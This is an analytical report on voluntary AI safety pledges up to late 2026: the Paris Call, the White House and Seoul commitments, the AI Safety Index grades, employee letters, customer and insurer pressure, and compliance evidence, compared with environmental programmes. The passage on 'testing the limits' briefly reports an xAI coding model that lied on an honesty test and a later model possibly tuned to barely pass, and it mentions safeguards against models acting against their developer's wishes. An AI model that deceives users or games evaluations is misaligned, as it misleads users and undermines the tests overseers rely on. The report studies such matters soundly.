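Macron tried again on 9 November with a meeting of about fifty participants, some by video. He had invited national leaders, the United Nations, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, and executives from seven companies, among them Sam Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) traces the meeting to talks between political and company leaders at the G7 summit in Évian that June. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but his government didn't sign.

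The declaration that the Dutch government published contains three commitments:

- **A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** Signatories will develop shared standards and tests, and publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and a public repository.
- **Responsibility according to each party's role.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support some outside evaluation, and build ways to shut models down. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
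- **Information sharing and early warning.** Signatories will work on reporting and rapid alerts for serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers safe channels for raising concerns.

The verbs show how much the developers were willing to accept. They "commit" to disclosing known risks and having a way to shut down their systems. They only "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities.

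In the strongest sentence, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. How much this commitment adds depends on the country. Mistral already answers to the European Commission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, whose government didn't sign and has no binding federal standards for their models.

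CeSIA said the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that its signatories set no shared limits on risk. They could, for example, have agreed not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. In Seoul, each company at least promised to set its own limit. The criticism is fair, but a limit that all the signatories accepted in one afternoon would probably have been too high to stop anything.

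Macron could offer mainly publicity and a share in shaping international standards. The declaration also offers companies the prospect of "legal certainty", which they would value if governments delivered it. Shortly before the meeting, Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the signatories, according to Global News. There is no evidence that the money depended on Cohere's signature. Still, a government that helps finance a developer can ask for safety measures as an investor, though few have tried.

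Plans for follow-up are limited. The French presidency's announcement didn't include a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That would be a natural deadline for adding test results to the shared repository, and it would be easy to check whether this had been done.

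### What brought in reluctant companies

The six cases differ a lot in how much they ask and in what happens to a company that signs and does nothing.

| Case | Companies | Most demanding promise | Deadline | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Outside testing before release | None | Bad publicity |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Don't build or release a model above the company's own risk limit | February 2025, for the policy | Bad publicity |
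| US testing agreements, 2024 | 2 | Early access to major models | Each major release | Loss of government help |
| EU Code, 2025 | More than two dozen | Serious incidents reported within days | Set dates | Closer legal scrutiny |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Outside auditor and board oversight | 31 December and 31 January | No penalty set |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 or 10 | A means of shutting models down | None | No penalty set |

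Meta, xAI and Nvidia provide the best test of an inducement, because each has not signed at least one of these texts. All three signed the White House accord, but six weeks later none signed the Paris Call. Both texts include outside evaluation, and the accord is stricter about it, so the amount of work can't explain why they signed the accord and not the Paris Call.

The identity of the host probably mattered. Trump's administration decides which chips Nvidia may export and had just shown that it could take a developer's model off the market. Macron has much less power over these companies. The wording may also have helped, because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own safety, while the Paris Call refers to oversight by national authorities. One case isn't enough to separate the two explanations, but both suggest approaching a reluctant American developer with a request from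 Washington for something the company can do by itself.

The EU's offer of lighter treatment brought in Google despite the company's complaints and got xAI to accept detailed safety rules, but it failed with Meta. Of the six inducements, only this one won broad agreement to duties this specific. It depended on a binding law, so a government without such a law can't make the same offer.

Government testers' expertise seems to be most persuasive to companies that already want to be tested. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the US institute, and both had promised outside testing a year earlier. For them, access to people with security clearances made testing more useful. No company that had publicly refused outside testing is known to have changed its mind because of the testers' expertise.

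The White House commitments of 2023 and the Paris Call gained signatures partly by asking for little that was new or easy to measure. The Seoul commitments did so by letting each company choose its own limit. Agreements with loose terms can still be worthwhile. The Seoul text left the content of a policy largely open but set a strict deadline, which seems to have been enough to make several late adopters publish. A government that can't get detailed terms should accept less detail but still insist on a deadline.

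## Ratings, open letters and pressure from staff and customers

Campaign groups and engineers have to influence AI developers indirectly, because they can't take a model off the market or promise lighter regulation. They can publish a comparison that makes a careless company look worse than its rivals, or win over people the company depends on, such as its researchers, customers or insurers.

### The AI Safety Index

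The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said of the first edition, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody." But the institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

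The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute gathers public documents and benchmark results and sends each company a questionnaire. Seven outside reviewers then grade each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much to weight each indicator. The final score is an average on the American university scale, which runs from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The July 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, so it doesn't reflect that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

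| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | No |
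| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | No |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. xAI's score of 0.65 is an F, but 0.7 would have been a D−. xAI would have reached that score if one of the seven reviewers had marked it about a third of a point higher throughout.

Two of the 37 indicators partly measure a company's relationship with the institute, because they record whether it answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's fears about advanced AI. An executive with a bad grade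 can therefore dismiss it as politics, although those two indicators can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

There is little evidence that the grades have changed anything. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had at first shown little or no interest in taking part. Five of the nine now answer it, a small change. No company is known to have credited its grade for a new safety practice. Meta's rating rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating these documents as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU.

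The grades don't seem to have deterred the year's largest retreat from a safety commitment either. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers criticised it for this, but it kept its C+ and first place.

Press coverage has more clearly changed a company's practice. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their equity. OpenAI quickly dropped the terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI安全指数* (a copy of its 2025 report on a Chinese website), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after that coverage.

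### Ratings and publicity in other industries

Researchers have better evidence from industries with more companies and a countable outcome. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred US companies whose environmental records the agency KLD had rated for ethical investors. It compared the ratings with the toxic emissions that the companies had to report to the government.

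KLD had suddenly extended its ratings to many more companies, choosing them by size rather than by how much they polluted. The researchers could therefore compare companies that had just received a poor rating with others that had received a better one or none. The poorly rated companies improved more. Most of the difference came from heavily regulated industries and from companies that could improve cheaply.

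Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how publicising one employer's safety violations affects nearby workplaces. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, generally about $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had probably behaved similarly, but only those above it were likely to appear in the local news. Johnson compared later inspections of workplaces near each group, looking at those in the same industry within five kilometres. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at these workplaces, and he estimated that the regulator would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

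AI developers would probably react less strongly than the firms in Johnson's study. A press release may bring a small building firm the only news coverage it ever gets, but OpenAI is in the news every day, so people learn little from one more bad grade. The firms in Johnson's study also knew that an inspector could turn up and fine them, whereas the Future of Life Institute has no power to inspect AI developers.

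Customers unhappy with Anthropic's C+ also have little reason to switch, because every other company in the index has a lower grade. If the grades do influence developers, Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that companies will start with the cheapest improvements, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. These would still be useful, but they could raise a developer's grade substantially without making its models any safer, and the index has no equivalent of an emissions register to reveal this.

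### The employees' letter

Johnson found some signs that employers improved their practices because they worried about how their own workers would react. AI developers have more reason than most to worry, because few people can do the work and rivals are always hiring. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive rather than a safety practice, but the episode showed the industry how much power they had.

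On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists senior signers including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. xAI was absent.

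Support was uneven even among the companies that took part. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a count that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are rough. Not signing doesn't mean disagreeing, but participation was far lower than in the near-unanimous revolt of 2023.

The signers feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing such development. One such tool might let a country check that another's data centres had stopped a training run. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want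 a pause".

That distinction let people sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or might never be necessary. thezvi thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was still too soft. He compared the signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is likely to collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commute. His criticism of the opening is fair, but a franker letter with fifty signatures would have been easier to ignore.

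OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this doesn't show that employees changed either company's position. The Future of Life Institute had recorded earlier that July that both companies already supported having the option to slow down, provided developers in several countries stopped together. Amodei had signed the letter himself. The request was addressed to Washington, so neither company had to do anything. The letter is probably better seen as staff and management lobbying the government together.

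The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios. In September he and other lab leaders backed a slower pace. The letter may have made this easier by showing that their researchers wouldn't revolt, but the Hugging Face break-in also caused alarm at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the signatures added.

The government has been less receptive. Two months after the letter, Trump said AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*) and hosted the signing of an accord that contained no tools for slowing down. The signatories later agreed on deadlines with officials, but the deadlines Reuters reported didn't add any such tools.

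Employees who want to change their own company's conduct would do better to ask for something the company can do by itself. At OpenAI, for instance, they could ask management to let anyone talk to Apollo's evaluators without prior approval. Fewer people would sign, particularly after the October firings, but management would find it harder to agree and then do nothing. Fifty signatures from researchers on the team that trains the next model could also matter more than a thousand from across the industry.

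### The parliamentarians and Google DeepMind

In August 2025, PauseAI organised a letter to Demis Hassabis that made a direct accusation. Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. That first version said little about outside testing, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. In Seoul, Google had promised to be open about how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing its models' risks. The signers argued that such a promise is worth little if the information arrives after millions of people have started using the model.

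They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to say which outsiders had tested each model and when.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered whether anyone outside had tested the model but left the complaint about timing unresolved. Google isn't known to have accepted the signers' definition of deployment.

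Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3, in November 2025. It published a model card at launch and said it had given the British institute early access. The parliamentarians may have contributed to this change, but Google had also just signed the EU Code, which requires a safety report on each covered model. That legal duty seems the more likely explanation.

Even so, the accusation was well made. It concerned one model, one promise and a few dates that anyone could check, so Google had to give a specific reply. The signers were also lawmakers, who could later vote to make the promise mandatory.

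### Customers, investors and insurers

A large customer, such as a bank that pays a developer millions of dollars a year, could insist on seeing an outside auditor's report before it uses a new model, or on being told about any serious incident within 48 hours. No big company is publicly known to have made a frontier developer accept such terms in 2025 or 2026, though contracts are usually secret.

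JPMorgan Chase has come closest to organizing customer pressure on AI developers. In April 2025 its head of security, Patrick Opet, published an open letter telling the bank's software suppliers to put security ahead of releasing new features quickly. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began approaching more than 40 companies in finance, energy, water and other critical industries about a joint effort on AI risks. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that the group would work out what safeguards are needed and share information with the government. The reported plan does not include bargaining with developers, though a developer would find it hard to refuse 40 such companies bargaining together.

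JPMorgan is also one of seven members of America's AI Deployer Council, which launched on 19 November 2026. The others are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. The council mainly wants a larger say in government policy. Salesforce, Docusign and six other technology companies had formed a similar group in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026), an account of the council's launch, mentions no demand that developers test their models, hire auditors or slow down.

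John Bailey, who advises the council, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using the models, which then have to deal with the risk. The seven companies could solve this without a new law by asking developers, in their contracts, to report incidents to them too.

The council also worries about abrupt shutdowns. Bailey fears that after an incident, a developer will suddenly withdraw a model that companies have built into critical systems. An airline that uses a model to plan its crews can't replace it quickly. But if big customers punish sudden shutdowns, a developer has another reason to leave a dangerous model running. The contract could instead require the developer to keep an older model ready as a replacement, which would make it easier to shut the dangerous one down.

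The most publicized customer demand was for fewer safety limits. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic gave up the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer with fewer scruples or less money might have given in.

Investors have set conditions on AI developers, though not about safety. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but kept the right to halve the amount if OpenAI didn't change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change. An investor could require outside audits in the same way, but none is known to have done so on that scale.

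Shareholder votes put weaker pressure on developers. At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for a human rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the votes, so a proposal they oppose can't pass. Mark Zuckerberg can block proposals at Meta in the same way.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A blanket exclusion gives companies no reason to become safer, because it applies however careful they are. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, instead ties insurance to an audit against its own safety standard. This gives companies a financial reason to adopt safety practices, but the standard covers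 AI agents that businesses sell and use, such as customer service bots, and not how a frontier developer trains its next model.

### When openness attracts criticism

A company that publishes its safety policy, test results and incidents gives critics more to criticize. METR could fault Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because Anthropic had published it. Similarly, critics could fault Google for breaking a promise it made in Seoul, but they could not fault DeepSeek for this because it had promised nothing.

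Suppose a company loses 3 points of reputation if it discloses an incident, 10 if it hides the incident and is found out, and none if it is never found out. Hiding the incident is then better for its reputation if the chance of exposure is below 30%. If critics are more lenient towards companies that disclose, so that they lose only 1 point, the threshold falls to 10%. Harsher treatment of cover-ups has a similar effect. Critics who are as angry about disclosed incidents as about cover-ups therefore encourage companies to keep quiet.

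The Future of Life Institute's grading favors companies that disclose their safety practices. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, and the five companies that answered its questionnaire have the five highest scores. Reviewers give little credit for a safety practice if they can't find evidence of it. This may be unfair to a careful company that says little in public, but giving such companies the benefit of the doubt would give others a reason to disclose less.

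News coverage doesn't have that safeguard. The July report criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, and these four also had the highest scores. Campaigners can fairly answer that a promise is worth little if nobody complains when a company breaks it. But a press release that criticises companies for this could also name those that never made the promise.

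Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need, and that openly scrutinised models are a check on the power of a few companies. One indicator, on whether a developer protects its safeguards against later retraining, does count against anyone who releases model weights. But Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release weights, and all three scored higher than Mistral. The reviewers' first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework, which it can do while still releasing its model weights.

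## Whether signatories do what they promised

No official had the job of checking whether companies kept the White House commitments of 2023, so outside researchers did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024. It is the most systematic test of an AI pledge so far.

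### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight commitments don't specify what counts as keeping them. The researchers split them into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it met it. News reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

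The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to publish anything.

| Commitment | Average | Behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such content got full marks |
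| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Indicators were vague, such as "protect children" |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Half the companies showed that outsiders had tested a model |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
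| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no points in the first and full marks in the second. Protecting weights is the weakest area either way. Companies have some excuse, since a detailed description of their security could help a thief. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so companies can publish something.

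The top figure in the table is too high. Eight companies got full marks for labelling audio and image content because they had no models that produce it. Without those points, the signatories earned 50% of the remaining available points.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways closer to the commitments. Size may explain the gap as well as timing does. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the average for the later group. (Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so it was hardly a typical early signer.)

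### What public evidence can't show

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that had excellent security but said nothing about it would score zero on protecting model weights.

A point doesn't prove much either, because the researchers relied on companies' descriptions of themselves. They did reject some claims. Salesforce got no point for paying people who find faults in its software, because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. In other cases the researchers had to be lenient because of the wording. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

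The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company described its models' capabilities, for example, but companies selling models would do that without a pledge. Measuring the pledge's effect would require data on what the companies did before July 2023 and what similar companies did without signing. The study has neither kind of data, and its authors don't claim to measure the effect.

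The scores are from a single date. The companies have since released many new models and rewritten several of their policies, so OpenAI's 83.3% is a poor guide to its conduct in 2026.

### The Seoul commitments after the deadline

The companies that signed in Seoul had the much clearer task of publishing a frontier safety policy before the French summit of February 2025. Just after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise.

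Eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had no such policy in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy. METR's count is a year old and some of the eight may have published one since, though Mistral apparently still had no full framework in July 2026.

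A 60% publication rate is poor when a company can keep the promise with a few weeks of writing, and many of the twelve published policies are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Low scores were likely because industries with decades of accidents behind them set a high standard, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

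Despite the promise in Seoul to define an intolerable level of risk, all twelve scored below 25% on setting a limit that outsiders could verify, and most used words such as "severe" without defining them. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. (Anthropic has since agreed to something close to this with METR.)

Some of the strongest promises came from companies with less dangerous models. G42 scored 90% on external audits because it promised one every year, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies like G42 may have something to teach the leaders, or that companies behind the frontier can promise more because nobody expects them to need the safeguards soon. If the second explanation is right, an ambitious document is weak evidence that a company is careful.

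### Models released ahead of the rules

Some developers have published the safety documents that outsiders expected late or not at all. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later.

OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, but OpenAI itself decided whether its model qualified.

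*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for The Midas Project, describes three later cases. The group campaigns against weak safety policies, so it has a reason to read the companies' rules strictly, but the cases include dates and numbers that others can check.

The clearest case involves xAI. In August 2025 it set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie on MASK, a test of honesty, and still be released. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have worked on the model until it barely passed the test.

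In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Its policy seemed to require safeguards to stop such a model from acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

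The case against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new safety tests after a material improvement. A spokesperson first said the tests of the older model applied, and then that Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

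Companies can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. In its draft policy of February 2025, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. The version it adopted that August omitted this promise and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of dangerous progress in AI research. In 2025 the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check. It also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors were already doing.

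Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers nonetheless described such retreats as "moving the goalposts".

Frequent revisions make it harder to check whether a company followed its policy, even when each revision is sensible. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. An auditor first has to establish which version applied on the day of a release.

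A strict rule can also distort the tests used to apply it. Holden Karnofsky said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could have forced a ruinous delay. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But an outsider who sees only that a company judged its model to be below the threshold can't tell whether the model lacks the capabilities or the pressure influenced the judgment.

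### What other industries can measure

Unlike AI researchers, environmental researchers have measurements for each factory or company before and after it joined a voluntary program, as well as a comparison group that never joined.

Companies that join a voluntary programme differ from those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups doesn't show whether the programme changed anything. Suppose six of ten AI developers already test their models before release. Five developers then sign a testing pledge, four that already test and one that doesn't, and none of the ten changes its practices. A survey would find that 80% of signatories test their models and only 40% of the others do, so the pledge would look successful even though it had no effect.

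Resources' *Eco-Certification in Developing Countries* describes the same problem with green labels, which have little effect if they mainly attract producers who are already green. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), from scientists who advise an international environmental fund, says the people who design certification projects typically ignore this problem. Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Members of Responsible Care, for instance, tended to pollute more than comparable companies when they joined.

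Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) pooled earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes in the US, covering more than 30,000 firms. Participants did worse than non-participants, according to a report on the research in the trade magazine Environmental Protection (*Study*, 2008). The gap was clearest in programmes whose members monitored themselves.

Pooling such different programmes gives only a rough average and can't fully remove selection bias. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that joining a programme improves a company's behaviour.

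How successful a voluntary programme appears can depend heavily on the baseline. Under 33/50, a well-studied programme, the EPA asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early, but cuts that companies had made between 1988 and the programme's start counted towards the goal.

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) compared chemical companies that joined the programme with companies that didn't, using a statistical model to correct for who joined. They found that joining significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) found that participants' releases had already been falling, and that the programme added little once they accounted for this trend.

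Two of the programme's 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the law already required companies to phase them out. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded those two and corrected for which companies chose to join, she found that the programme hadn't reduced emissions in several key industries.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. For example, someone might credit a voluntary pledge for Google's prompt report on Gemini 3, when the EU's AI Act is the more likely cause.

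Sustainability certification has a similarly mixed record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found only 37 studies that tried to measure the effects of certification. Fourteen used credible methods, and six of those found environmental or social benefits. These few credible studies don't show that certification usually fails, but they give little reason to be confident in it.

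### Early and late joiners

Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied 133 US electricity companies. Some had joined Climate Challenge, a programme in which companies agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. As a group, members didn't clearly do better than companies that stayed out, but early joiners cut their emissions more than late joiners did.

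The early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their states, so they had more reason to show results. By the time the others joined, the programme had a good reputation, and they could benefit from it while doing little. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call this symbolic cooperation, which is close to symbolic adoption of AI pledges.

The White House scores show a similar gap between early and late signatories, but they are weaker evidence. Delmas and Montes-Sancho could follow each company's emissions over several years, while the AI scores come from a single date. Some of the later AI signatories also had little to do with the risks the commitments cover. It makes little sense to mark down a company for failing to protect model weights if it mostly uses other developers' models.

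Anyone persuading developers to sign should still expect less follow-through from late signatories than from early ones. It would be sensible to ask late signatories within a few months for evidence of what they have done, before they have benefited much from the credit for signing.

### What makes companies follow through

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares ways of governing AI using three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. The record of AI pledges suggests that another condition should come before these, which is that the promise is specific enough that a signatory could break it.

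xAI's 50% limit was specific enough that anyone who read it and the test result could see the conflict. By contrast, "protect children" could describe almost anything a company does, and wording like this often led the two people scoring companies on the White House commitments to disagree. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies with different roles make different commitments.

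A promise can be specific without including a number. For example, a promise to publish the safety report on the day the public can first use the model would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Outside checks matter most when a company has to judge its own model. The pooled environmental results support this, since programmes with self-monitoring did worst. However, companies that expect to fail an inspection may avoid programmes that have one, so inspectors could find good behaviour that inspection didn't cause.

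A check also has to cover whether a company's procedures work. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a company that followed useless procedures could pass. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks were still limited.

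None of the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline is known to have lost a contract or been barred from signing a later agreement because of it. Mistral even signed the Paris Call in November 2026. Governments could impose a simple consequence by letting companies sign a new declaration only if they have done what they promised in the last one. They have been reluctant to try this, presumably because they could then invite fewer chief executives.

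The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that without a common legal minimum, a few motivated companies adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic ones. This fits the environmental evidence, but it doesn't show which of the three features would help most. Programmes with specific promises often have outside checks too, and there are too few AI pledges to separate the effects of the two.

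Researchers could use the White House accord to test whether a pledge changes what companies do. Before the first deadline, at the end of December 2026, they could record which of the six signatories already have an internal checking team and an external auditor, and whether Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign, have them. They could then check all eight companies again in mid-2027. Two companies make a very small comparison group, and the White House didn't choose the signatories at random. But if the six had hired auditors and the other two hadn't, that would be better evidence that a pledge works than anyone has now.

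### The case for imperfect pledges

Yoshua Bengio called the Seoul commitments "an important step forward in establishing an international governance regime" but also called for more formal regulation to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. On this view, a weak promise gives people a standard to hold a company to. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the signatories also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments. A critic can therefore fairly ask any of them for a progress report.

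There is decent evidence for this defence. The British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a commitment only because Google had made one. Companies can also make it easier to check whether they have kept their commitments. Anthropic publishes a page listing what it says it has done to meet each of its voluntary commitments. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept them all, but Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers publish similar pages.

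The defence is much weaker for vague pledges. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept its promise, the company gets the credit for signing and critics have nothing definite to complain about. A vague pledge can even do harm, because it may lead officials and customers to think somebody has dealt with the problem.

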